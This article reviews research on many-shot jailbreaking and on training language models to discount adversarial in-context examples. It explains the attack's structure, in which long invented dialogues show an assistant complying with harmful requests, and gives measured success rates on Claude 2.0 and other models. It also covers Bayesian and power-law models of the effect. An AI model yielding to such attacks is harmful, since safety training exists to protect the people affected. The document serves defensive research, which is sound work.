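# Training language models to discount adversarial evidence in their context

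## What is evidence in context, and why train a model to discount it?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train chat models to behave in certain ways, such as refusing requests for help with building a weapon. But the preceding text also shapes a model's answer, and examples shape it strongly. After twenty questions answered in rhyme, the model will probably answer the twenty-first in rhyme too. An attacker can use this effect by filling a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant does what the model would normally refuse to do, then adding a real request. With enough exchanges, models that refuse the request on its own have often complied.

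Evidence in context consists of examples in the prompt that indicate what sort of text this is, and therefore what should come next. A model should usually use this evidence. In an attack, however, the evidence is adversarial, meaning that someone made it up to change the model's answer. A model that discounts adversarial evidence gives it less weight. Researchers have tried several ways of training models to do this, and they disagree about how well any of them works.

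### From text predictor to assistant

A chat model starts with pretraining. Developers have the model predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that responds to a question about the capital of France with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

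Supervised fine-tuning teaches a pretrained language model to answer requests. The model trains on conversations with good replies, still by predicting the next token, but usually only the replies count towards the error. The next stage uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank different answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a reward model. It takes pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer and adjusts the weights to increase the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, measured against a fixed copy of the model. Lambert points out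 that both probabilities often fall, with the rejected answer's falling further.

Developers now tend to add another round of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented models, describes all the training stages in order, from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning to reinforcement learning.

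These stages leave dispositions in the weights, meaning tendencies to behave in certain ways. A fairly harmless one is the tendency to agree with the user. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks this tendency through the training of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, where the rate of such agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage and persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed. Refusing harmful requests is also a disposition, and a model that nearly always refuses still has a small probability of complying.

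It also comes late. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, cites figures for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model, which used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing for pretraining, 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning. The share used for the later stages has grown since then. Even so, these models had far more practice at continuing the patterns in a text than at behaving as assistants, though the amount of computing is only a rough guide to how firmly a model has learned a habit.

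A chat model also has to keep track of who is speaking. Software turns the conversation into one sequence of tokens, with special markers showing where each turn begins and which role it belongs to. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, defines five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. Assistant messages are the model's own output, and tool messages carry the results of programs such as a web search. (Other AI developers often use "system" for the application builder's standing instructions.) When instructions conflict, system messages outrank developer messages, and developer messages outrank user messages. Assistant and tool messages have no authority by default.

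Under this scheme, developers may send "assistant" messages that the model never wrote, so the label on a turn does not prove where the turn came from. The ranking also mainly concerns instructions, but a prompt full of examples can contain no instruction that breaks a rule. OpenAI does ask that lower-ranking text, including the assistant's own earlier messages, not affect how the model interprets higher-ranking principles. Whether training can achieve this is an empirical question.

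### Learning from the prompt

Suppose a prompt contains the line "h.o/u!s e = house", a few more pairs of garbled and clean words, and finally "g!a.r/d e.n =". A capable model completes the last line with "garden", though nobody has told it the task and its weights don't change. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from examples in the prompt alone. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term and demonstrated it on this type of task with OpenAI's GPT-3. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, and more steeply in larger models. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as fitted in its context window, typically between 10 and 100.

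In-context learning is temporary. Millière stresses in *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) that nothing persists once the prompt is gone, because no weights have changed. It may not be learning in the full sense either. Brown and colleagues left open whether the examples teach GPT-3 a new task or help it recognise one from its pretraining.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that on many tasks with a large number of possible labels, performance was still rising after thousands of examples in the prompt. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) reports that classification and summarisation benefit clearly from longer prompts, but that the usual classification tasks mainly test whether a model can find the examples most like the new question. Bertsch and colleagues likewise attribute the gains to something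 other than encoding many examples together. Part of the improvement therefore comes from a better chance that one of the examples closely matches the new question, though it may look like the effect of accumulating evidence.

### The many-shot attack

For years, limits on prompt length restricted what anyone could do with examples. At the start of 2023 a model could take in about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), some models accepted a million or more. Longer prompts made many-shot jailbreaking possible, and nearly all later work on defences starts from the first measurements of that attack.

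Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, used hundreds of examples in a jailbreak method that others had tried with a handful. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. In this method, the prompt is an invented dialogue in which a user makes a series of harmful requests and an assistant complies with each one, followed by the real request. Each invented exchange is one shot, and N is the number of shots.

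Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model of 2023. The attack had no effect on it with 5 shots but worked consistently with 256, on requests that ranged from insults to violent and deceptive content. For the more serious requests, the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens, and the share of harmful answers was still rising at the longest length tested. Another experiment tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B with yes/no personality questions about traits such as psychopathy. About 128 shots were enough to make all five models give the undesirable answers. This number is not a general threshold, because a one-word answer about one's character departs much less from training than a page of dangerous instructions. Llama 2's limit of 4,096 tokens also left room only for short examples.

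All five models are long out of date, but the effect has persisted to some extent in later models. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the internal representation of one fixed harmful question in two small open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. As the number of shots before the question rose from 1 to 16, the representation moved step by step from the region where harmful requests normally lie to the region of benign ones. The measurement is a two-dimensional projection of a much larger space, so it shows the direction of the movement better than its size.

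Harmless tasks show the same pattern as the attacks, which complicates any defence. Anil and colleagues ran six ordinary question sets, including TriviaQA and a test of logical reasoning, and the models' predictions improved with the number of examples along the same type of curve as in the attacks. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also tended to learn faster from examples, including harmful ones. The researchers infer that the attack probably works through the same mechanisms as in-context learning in general. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape.

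If this is right, a defence has to weaken one use of an ability that people want to keep. A moderator might paste in two hundred abusive comments, each with its correct label, and ask the model to label the next one. The model should give those examples full weight, even though they are abusive. A model that had learned to ignore long runs of unpleasant text would resist the attack, but it would also ignore the moderator's examples.

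Some defenses leave the model's weights unchanged. A shorter limit on prompts would stop the attack, but it would also rule out the other uses of long prompts. Adding text to the prompt can help too. When Anil and colleagues put a written warning before and after a 205-shot attack, its success rate on deceptive requests fell from 61% to 2%, whereas putting examples of refusals in front lowered it only to 54%. They had not yet measured how the warnings affected ordinary work. Such defenses also work only where someone has installed them, and anyone who runs an open model on their own machine can leave them out. The main reason to try training instead is that a change in the weights would be present in every copy of the model. Anthropic reported that the first attempts "merely delayed the jailbreak".

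### Measuring a push

The percentage of harmful answers is too coarse a measure to define "delayed". A model that complies once in a thousand attempts and one that complies once in a hundred both look safe in a test of twenty prompts, even though the second complies ten times as often. Researchers therefore often measure the probability that the model assigns to a harmful answer, which they can do even when the model would almost never produce it.

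The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of that probability. A more likely answer has a lower NLL, so a successful attack reduces it. Anil and colleagues average the NLL over many requests and many random choices of examples. The log-odds of one outcome against another are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the only alternatives are complying, with probability p, and refusing, the log-odds of complying are log(p/(1−p)). The values below use natural logarithms.

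| Probability of complying | NLL | Log-odds of complying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.91 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 4.61 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 2.30 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.60 |

When the model rarely complies, the log-odds are close to the NLL with its sign reversed. Once it complies more than half the time, the NLL flattens out towards zero while the log-odds keep rising. The table also shows why an attack can seem to do nothing for a while and then suddenly work. The step from 0.1% to 1% is about as large in log-odds as the step from 50% to 90%, but on a chart of percentages the first step is invisible and the second is large. An attack that seems to have no effect at 5 shots may already have raised the log-odds considerably.

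The NLL directly measures how likely the bad answer to a yes/no question is, but it is only an indirect sign of how likely a model is to write a harmful paragraph. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its NLL is the sum of the tokens' NLLs. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 60%, has an NLL of about 102, which means the model has almost no chance of producing exactly that text. The model may still be quite likely to write something equally harmful in other words.

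Training might protect a model either by lowering its initial log-odds of complying or by reducing how much each shot raises them. Suppose a model starts at log-odds of −6, which is a chance of complying of about one in 400, and for simplicity that every shot adds 0.5. It reaches even odds after 12 shots. One training method lowers the starting point to −12 and leaves the effect of each shot unchanged. Another leaves the starting point at −6 and halves the effect of each shot to 0.25. Both models now reach even odds after 24 shots, so a test with 24 shots would find no difference between them.

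The two models differ at every other number of examples. With no examples in the prompt, the first complies about once in 160,000 attempts and the second about once in 400. At 48 examples, the first model's log-odds of complying are +12 and the second's are +6, and the gap widens from there. Neither is safe against an attacker with unlimited room, because if each example raises the log-odds by the same amount, however small, enough examples will make the model likely to comply. A model would stay safe only if the effect of each added example shrank quickly enough or was zero. The log-odds with no examples are called the intercept, and the amount each example adds is the slope. For each training method, the question is therefore whether it lowers the intercept or the slope.

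## How does the Bayesian account separate a trained leaning from the weight of evidence?

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis when evidence comes in. To apply it to a many-shot attack, take two hypotheses about the transcript in the prompt. Under c, the assistant in it is one that complies with harmful requests. Under c′, it is one that refuses them. If x stands for the examples, the rule is

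P(c | x) / P(c′ | x) = [P(c) / P(c′)] × [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)]

The left side is the odds of c after the examples. The first ratio on the right is the odds before any example. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the examples are under c than under c′. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log-odds after the examples = prior log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio

If the examples are independent given the hypothesis, the last term is a sum of one contribution per example. If those contributions are equal, the log-odds rise linearly with the number of examples. A trained leaning towards refusal lowers the line's starting point. The line's slope depends on how much better c predicts each example than c′ does.

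Suppose a model gives the compliant assistant a prior probability of 0.1%, which is −6.91 in log-odds, and each invented exchange is three times as likely under c as under c′. Each exchange then adds log 3, or about 1.10, to the log-odds. After six exchanges the log-odds are −0.32, and after seven they are +0.78, which is a probability of 69%.

An exchange that is equally likely under both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence for either one, however unpleasant its content. The moderator's two hundred correctly labelled comments have a ratio close to 1, because a well-behaved assistant would label them the same way.

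Researchers often call these probabilities the model's "beliefs", as shorthand for what the output probabilities imply. The mathematics doesn't require any richer sense of belief. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) gives a small illustration, in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct played a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant while answering a neutral question about the stars. Under a prompt that did not match the role, the model at first gave low probability to the tokens of such an answer, but the average surprise fell as the text went on. One speculative reading in the paper is that the model moves from a prior favouring the ordinary assistant towards the role. A model that merely picked up the pirate's vocabulary would probably show a similar fall.

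### Where the idea comes from

According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to interpret in-context learning this way. It argues that a pretraining document usually keeps to one subject and one format, and that a model predicts the next words better if it can infer both. Xie and colleagues call what the model infers a latent concept. Short biographies, for instance, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 puts the highest probability on "Polish", because the first two lines have narrowed down the concept.

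In the Bayesian account, the model's prediction is an average over all concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt. A prompt with n examples multiplies the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one by exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially and only the right one is left. The exponent n·r is the sum of the examples' contributions, as in the two-hypothesis case.

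The proof assumes an artificial language, whose documents come from hidden Markov models (processes that step between unseen states and emit a token at each step), and a network that has learned this language perfectly. Unrelated examples strung together don't look like a normal document, so each one must carry enough information about the concept to outweigh the mismatch. When Xie and colleagues trained small networks on such a language, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It also depended on their order, which wouldn't happen if the network only summed independent contributions from each example.

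The theory covers only pretraining, so it doesn't address refusal training. Later work had to assume that training after pretraining changes a prior, a likelihood or both. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) gives some support for treating the prior as a product of training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on toy problems such as estimating the mix of colours in an urn from the balls drawn so far. The predictions came close to one of two Bayesian formulas, depending on how varied the training urns were and how long training lasted. One formula's prior allows only the urns seen in training, while the other's allows any urn.

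### A law with explicit priors

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the idea into a curve that can be fitted to measurements. In the two-hypothesis case, their law for the probability of the behaviour after n examples is

p(n) = [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn)]

Here ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the prior probabilities of the behaviour's hypothesis and its rival, and P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that these two hypotheses, respectively, give to the same example of the behaviour. K is an efficiency coefficient that lets an example count for more or less than one Bayesian update. The derivation treats every example as identical and as one update, but a real model processes text token by token, and some examples are more informative than others. In Arora and colleagues' experiments with small networks on the artificial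 language of Xie and colleagues, K tended to be higher when the examples were longer.

The two terms in the denominator are the weights of the two hypotheses after n examples. Dividing one by the other and taking the logarithm gives

log-odds = log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + n·K·log(P⁺/P⁻)

This is again a straight line, with an intercept that contains only the priors and a slope of K·log(P⁺/P⁻). Training could therefore flatten the line by reducing K, by making the model worse at the bad behaviour (a lower P⁺), or by making the examples more likely under a well-behaved assistant (a higher P⁻). The log-odds alone can't distinguish these, because the slope depends only on the product of K and log(P⁺/P⁻). The full curve helps a little because it levels off at P⁺, but the data don't show P⁻ directly. Arora and colleagues force some of these hidden values to be equal to avoid fitting noise.

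In the law, the probability of the behaviour is also separate from the probability of the hypothesis. If ρ⁺ = 0.01, P⁺ = 0.9, P⁻ = 0.3 and K = 1, then with no examples the behaviour has a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99, or about 31%, although the hypothesis that favours it has a probability of only 1%. That hypothesis starts at log-odds of −4.60, gains 1.10 per example and becomes the more probable one at the fifth. With K = 0.5, it needs nine examples. A model that already misbehaves in about a third of cases may therefore still have a strong prior against the hypothesis that the text calls for misbehaviour.

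Arora and colleagues built the law partly to find out which of these terms safety training changes. They do not conclude that language models are Bayesian learners, since non-Bayesian curves fitted about as well.

### Examples that count for less and less

If the log-odds change linearly with the number of examples, the hundredth example counts as much as the first. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) starts with this linear form. A hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for each example whose answer it gets wrong. All the answers in the prompt fit the target persona, so c loses nothing and c′ loses an amount proportional to the number of examples, N.

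Following Wurgaft and colleagues, Bigelow and colleagues then bend the line into a curve to match earlier experiments, including those of Anil and colleagues, which found that the NLL of the next answer falls as a power law in the number of shots. If the nth example contributes A/n^α, the first N examples together contribute about A·N^(1−α)/(1−α), or γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α). With α = 0.5, the first shot adds γ and the hundredth adds about a twentieth of that.

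The discount α is an empirical correction. Bayes' rule gives α = 0 for independent examples of equal strength, so a fitted α above zero means either that the examples carry overlapping information or that the model does not combine them by Bayes' rule.

The complete model is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the prior log-odds and γ the evidence weight. (One earlier equation in the paper carries a minus sign that seems to belong to a different convention for the logistic function, the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into probabilities. In the final formula, more examples of the persona make its answers more likely.)

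The term a·m stands for activation steering, a way of changing a model's output by altering its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Bigelow and colleagues average the activations at one layer over texts that end in the persona's answer, then subtract the average for texts that end in the opposite answer. The result is a direction called the steering vector. Adding m times this vector to the activations pushes the model towards the persona, or away from it if m is negative. If the model represents the persona as a single direction, each unit of m should add the same amount, a, to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains, just as a change of prior would.

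The formula is simpler than Arora and colleagues' law because it equates the probability of the persona's answer with the probability of the persona itself, as if c always produced that answer and c′ never did. This can only be an approximation, since if it were literally true, one example would be enough to tell c from c′. The simplification makes b easy to interpret as the log-odds of the persona's answer with no examples and no steering.

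### Testing the model with steering vectors

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions, one for each persona: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question is whether the model would say a given statement. The persona's answer is "yes" to half and "no" to the rest, so always agreeing would not reproduce the persona. Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of examples in the context, testing 25 values from 0 to 128 with 100 random sequences for each, and repeated this at different steering strengths. For each persona, they fitted the four constants a, b, γ and α to 725 averages covering 29 steering strengths.

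They then left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the model to the others and predicted the missing results. Predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.97 for the crossover points, where the number of shots made the persona's answer as likely as the trained one. Positive steering moved the learning curves towards fewer shots and negative steering moved them towards more, much as a change of prior would.

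These held-out results show that the formula extends to unseen steering strengths. They don't test whether it extends to longer prompts, because every fit used the whole range up to 128 shots. Much of the data also lies on long plateaus near a probability of 1, where almost any S-shaped curve would fit well. The crossover points are a harder test because the probabilities change fastest there.

Other models gave similar results. For Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the overall correlations were 0.98 and 0.97, and the correlations for the crossover points were 0.91 and 0.97. Llama-3.1-70B also reached 0.98 overall, but it adopted the personas after only a few examples. The speed alone doesn't show whether it had a weaker prior against them or a larger evidence weight. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits the model was already inclined to show. The formula also fitted a task without personas,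 in which Llama-3.1-8B had to learn scrambled labels for the sentiment of financial news (0.96).

Steering resembled a change of prior only over a limited range of strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, its effect on the log-odds was roughly linear for strengths m between −3 and 3 on the psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism questions, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two sets. At very large strengths, the answers drifted to chance, even after many examples. In phi-4-mini-instruct, another small model, steering had no clear effect.

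The timing of the steering also matters. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave models a record of coin tosses and steered their prediction of the next one. A vector applied at every position acted as an offset on the log-odds, which new tosses did not remove. When the vector was applied only once, at the end of the record, sixteen new tosses left at most 12% of its effect in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B, while ordinary records kept 42% and 43% of theirs. A neutral passage of the same length did not erase the vector's effect, so the new evidence was responsible. A newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, retained the effect of a vector applied once about as well as that of a real record.

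Trained weights act on every token, so a disposition from training is probably more like the vector that stays in place. Neither group tested this by training a model.

### Does the prior really just add?

The separation depends on the prior being added at full strength, whatever evidence follows. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured this for a different type of evidence. They recorded the probability a model gave each possible answer to a problem, then showed it a candidate answer from a tool or a user. Under Bayes' rule, an answer that starts one unit of log-odds further ahead should still be one unit further ahead after the evidence. On arithmetic problems, nine models kept only 0.20 to 0.65 of that unit.

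If refusals behaved the same way, training that lowered b by 5 would provide only 1 to 3.25 units of protection once the prompt included the examples. A single proposed sum is very different from two hundred invented exchanges, so these figures shouldn't be applied to refusals. But they show that a prior measured on an empty prompt may carry less weight in a long one.

*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a related failure. Models judged whether texts were AI-written after being told what share of them were. An ideal observer would use that share to add the same amount to the log-odds for every text. Base models shifted all texts alike, but by only 6% to 51% of the correct amount. After post-training (the stages that turn a base model into an assistant), five of six model families shifted too far, and by different amounts for different texts, so the change was no longer purely a change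 of prior.

Even for a perfect Bayesian, the prior and the effect of new evidence are fully separate only when there are two fixed hypotheses. Li and colleagues compare one head in two tosses with twenty heads in forty. An observer who starts with no view about the coin predicts heads with a probability of 0.5 in both cases, but one more head raises the first prediction to 0.60 and the second to only 0.51. Both observers follow Bayes' rule, but the second has seen more tosses, so each new one changes the prediction less. A trained disposition could in principle resist new evidence in the same way, and this resistance would appear as a smaller γ or a larger α in a two-hypothesis model fitted to the data.

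### The crossover point and its ambiguity

Setting the log-odds in Bigelow and colleagues' formula to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

The following example has no steering (m = 0) and sets α to 0.5, so N* is the square of −b/γ. The constants are invented for illustration.

| b | γ | N* | Log-odds at 0 shots | At 100 shots | At 900 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
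| −10 | 1 | 100 | −10 | 0 | +20 |
| −15 | 1 | 225 | −15 | −5 | +15 |
| −10 | 0.5 | 400 | −10 | −5 | +5 |
| −20 | 1 | 400 | −20 | −10 | +10 |

In the first row, the probability of the bad behaviour rises from 12% at 64 shots to 88% at 144. Lowering the prior from −10 to −15 moves the crossover from 100 shots to 225, and a steering vector with a·m = −5 would have the same effect. Either halving the evidence weight or doubling the prior from −10 to −20 moves the crossover to 400 shots. With α fixed, N* depends only on the ratio of b to γ, so we can't tell from the crossover point alone which of the two has changed.

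A change in α would make it even harder to separate a trained leaning from the weight of evidence. With b = −10 and γ = 1, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the crossover from 100 shots to 316, and raising it to 0.9 moves it to ten billion. Under this formula, enough examples will outweigh the trained leaning whenever α is below 1, but that may take far more examples than fit in any prompt a model can read.

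Measurements at other lengths can separate the leaning from the evidence. With no examples and no steering, the formula reduces to b, and subtracting b from the log-odds at every other length leaves only the contribution of the evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses this subtraction to compare how far different models move from their starting points when given up to sixteen pieces of evidence. The model that moved most, Qwen3 without its reasoning mode, also made the least accurate probability forecasts, so moving further in response to evidence is not a sign of good judgement.

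For refusals, the starting point b may be too low to estimate by counting harmful answers. At b = −10, a model complies about once in 22,000 attempts, and at b = −20, about once in 485 million.

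## Can a measured curve tell a lower starting point from slower learning?

Much of the evidence on training against many-shot attacks comes from curves that Anil and colleagues fitted to negative log-likelihoods (NLLs). These curves also have an intercept and a slope, but both differ from the quantities with the same names in the Bayesian account.

### The power law

For every type of attack they tried, Anil and colleagues found that the NLL of the harmful answer fell with the number of shots roughly as

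NLL = C·N^(−s) + K0

C sets the height of the curve, s sets how fast it falls, and K0 is the level it approaches in very long prompts. (The original paper writes α for s.) If K0 is zero, then log NLL = log C − s·log N, which is a straight line with slope −s on log-log axes. At s = 0.2, each doubling of the number of shots then cuts the NLL by 13%.

Suppose an attack works once the NLL has fallen to some level L. If K0 is zero, the attack needs (C/L)^(1/s) shots, so raising the intercept, log C, by 1 multiplies the number of shots by e^(1/s). This factor is about 7.4 for s = 0.5 and about 148 for s = 0.2, where an attack that took 10 shots would take about 1,480. Anil and colleagues accept that such a delay might be enough for a model with a limited context window. But anything that brings the intercept back down, such as adding a second jailbreak method, shortens the attack by the same factor.

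They would therefore prefer training that lowers s or raises K0. If s were zero, extra shots would have no effect. If K0 were positive, the probability of the harmful answer could never exceed e^(−K0), which is about 0.7% for K0 = 5. In their own training runs, mainly the intercept moved.

They interpret the intercept as the likelihood of the bad answer with no examples. This is only loosely right, because on a logarithmic axis the intercept lies at one shot, and at zero shots the formula gives an infinite NLL. An appendix to their paper proposes a "bounded" power law, C·(1 + N/n_c)^(−s) + K0, which has a finite value at zero shots and stays nearly flat until N approaches the constant n_c. It fit the results on the psychopathy questions well even at small N, but it has one more constant to adjust.

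### Two kinds of slope

The Bayesian slope is the amount each shot adds to the log-odds. The slope on a log-log plot is the ratio of the proportional change in NLL to the proportional change in the number of shots, N. The proportional change in NLL depends on its starting value, so the prior affects the log-log slope too.

The table shows this calculation for four hypothetical models that can only comply or refuse, and whose log-odds of complying rise linearly. s and log C come from the straight line through the NLLs at 10 and 50 shots on a log-log plot.

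| Log-odds of complying | NLL at 10 shots | NLL at 50 shots | s | log C | Shots to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 + 0.1N | 9.00 | 5.01 | 0.36 | 3.04 | 100 |
| −15 + 0.1N | 14.00 | 10.00 | 0.21 | 3.12 | 150 |
| −10 + 0.05N | 9.50 | 7.50 | 0.15 | 2.59 | 200 |
| −20 + 0.2N | 18.00 | 10.00 | 0.37 | 3.73 | 100 |

The models in the first two rows differ only in their priors, and each shot adds 0.1 to the log-odds in both. Yet s falls from 0.36 in the first row to 0.21 in the second, while log C hardly moves. From the log-log plot, a researcher would conclude that training had slowed in-context learning by about 40% and left the starting point alone, when in fact only the starting point changed. The NLL falls by about 4 in both models, but it starts at 9 in the first and 14 in the second, so the proportional drop is smaller in the second. Halving the evidence weight, as in the third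 row, lowers both s and log C. On a log-log plot, a lower log C would normally count as a loss of protection.

Conversely, when only the intercept moves on a log-log plot, the model's response to each example may have changed along with its prior. If training doubles C and leaves s unchanged, the NLL doubles at every N (with K0 at zero). As long as the bad answer is unlikely, the log-odds are close to the NLL with its sign reversed, so each shot adds twice as much to the log-odds as before. With s = 0.2, going from 10 to 50 shots raises the log-odds by about 1.7 when C = 10 and by about 3.5 when C = 20. The second model starts much further from complying, but it also responds more strongly to every example.

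If only the prior changed, by contrast, lowering b by 5 would add 5 to the NLL at every N where the bad answer is still unlikely. A fit with K0 free to vary could record this as a rise of 5 in K0. But K0 represents a permanent floor, and enough evidence can outweigh a prior. A curve fitted only to short prompts might therefore predict protection that disappears in longer ones.

Once the bad answer is very likely, however, the NLL is close to the probability of not giving that answer, so the log-odds are approximately s·log N − log C. In this region, adding 1 to log C lowers the log-odds by 1 at every N, as a lower prior would. Anil and colleagues' curves for yes/no personality questions reach this region, with NLLs far below 1, but their curves for models at different stages of training do not, because those NLLs are around 100 or higher.

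The quality of the fit can't settle which description is right. When Arora and colleagues fitted four laws (their Bayesian law, the power law, the bounded power law and a logistic curve) to seven instruction-tuned models, the average errors were all between 0.160 and 0.168. (The error is the typical miss divided by the average measured probability.)

### Wording and willingness

An NLL of 100 or more is too large to come mainly from a low probability of complying. Anil and colleagues score whole answers, so the NLL of a particular harmful answer is the sum of two parts, one for the probability that the model complies and one for the probability that it then uses exactly those words.

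If a model's compliance rate rises from 0.1% to 99%, the willingness part of the NLL falls by 6.9 nats (the unit of NLL with natural logarithms). In Anil and colleagues' plots, the insulting answers have NLLs of roughly 100 to 160 nats, and the deceptive ones are above 500. For a 500-nat answer, a fall of 6.9 nats is about 1.4%, so any larger drop has to come from the wording.

Examples make the wording of the final answer easier to predict because they usually come from the same collection as that answer. In these experiments, a model without harmlessness training wrote the harmful answers, so a long prompt shows the target model their usual length, layout and tone. Harmless answers to harmless questions had NLLs similar to those of the harmful answers, about 240 to 320 nats, although there was nothing to refuse.

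A change in the model's wording can also make training look more protective than it is. During one of the reinforcement learning runs, the NLL of harmless answers rose. Anil and colleagues suggest that training had moved the model's own way of writing away from the fixed answers used in the test. The same drift would raise the NLL of harmful answers even if the model were just as willing to comply.

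Averaging the NLL over tokens doesn't remove the problem. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) plot the logarithm of the average NLL per token. For answers of equal length, dividing by the token count lowers a straight log-log line without changing its slope, and most of the average still comes from the answer's wording. They call the NLL a proxy for the probability of misbehaviour, and they also had two other language models judge complete replies.

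Ackerman and Panickssery tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without any extra training, on attacks that used made-up labels in place of the model's real markers for user and assistant turns. On one set of harmful questions, the NLL of the harmful answers still fell as shots were added, but at 48 shots each judge rated 99 of the 100 replies appropriate. The two researchers conclude that the level of the NLL matters as well as its slope.

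### When training sharpens every probability

A language model gives each possible next token a score, divides the scores by a number called the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities. Lowering the temperature shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect even if the temperature setting stays the same.

When a model chooses between complying and refusing, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds. This turns the model in the first row of the table into the one in the last row. Both reach even odds at 100 shots, because the prior and the evidence weight double together. On the log-log plot, however, s barely changes and log C rises by 0.69, so the rule for the intercept would wrongly give almost seven times as many shots for the attack on the second model.

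Anil and colleagues checked whether a shift of this kind could explain the large rise in the intercept during reinforcement learning. They measured the NLL of insulting answers from Claude 2.0 at six temperatures between 0.7 and 1.9. If training had only made the model's output distribution too sharp, a higher temperature should have undone most of the rise. The best temperature, 1.3, lowered the intercept by much less than training had raised it.

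This makes uniform sharpening unlikely to be the main cause. But the check used whole answers, so it mostly shows which temperature best fits their wording. Training could sharpen the decision to refuse far more than the choice of words that follows, and applying one temperature to every token would not reveal that.

Another way to deal with sharpening is to use a ratio. In their coin-tossing experiments, Li and colleagues measured how strongly a model's prediction followed the share of heads in an old record and how strongly it followed the share in new tosses. Dividing the first by the second and multiplying by the number of new tosses gives how many new tosses the old record is worth. Anything that scales both effects equally cancels out. For an ideal observer, a record of 64 tosses is worth 64 new ones, but for the nine models tested it was worth between 20 and 53.

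For refusals, the corresponding ratio is −b/γ, the prior measured in units of evidence. Sharpening does not affect this ratio, but we can't use it to tell whether training changed b or γ, for the same reason that we can't use the crossover point.

### What success rates hide

Attack success rates avoid the problem of wording because a judge can recognise a harmful answer however the model phrases it. But they are less informative near 0% and 100%. In Anil and colleagues' tests on illegal or regulated goods, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers 0% of the time at every length up to 8 shots, then 0.4% at 16, 11.7% at 32 and 57.4% at 205.

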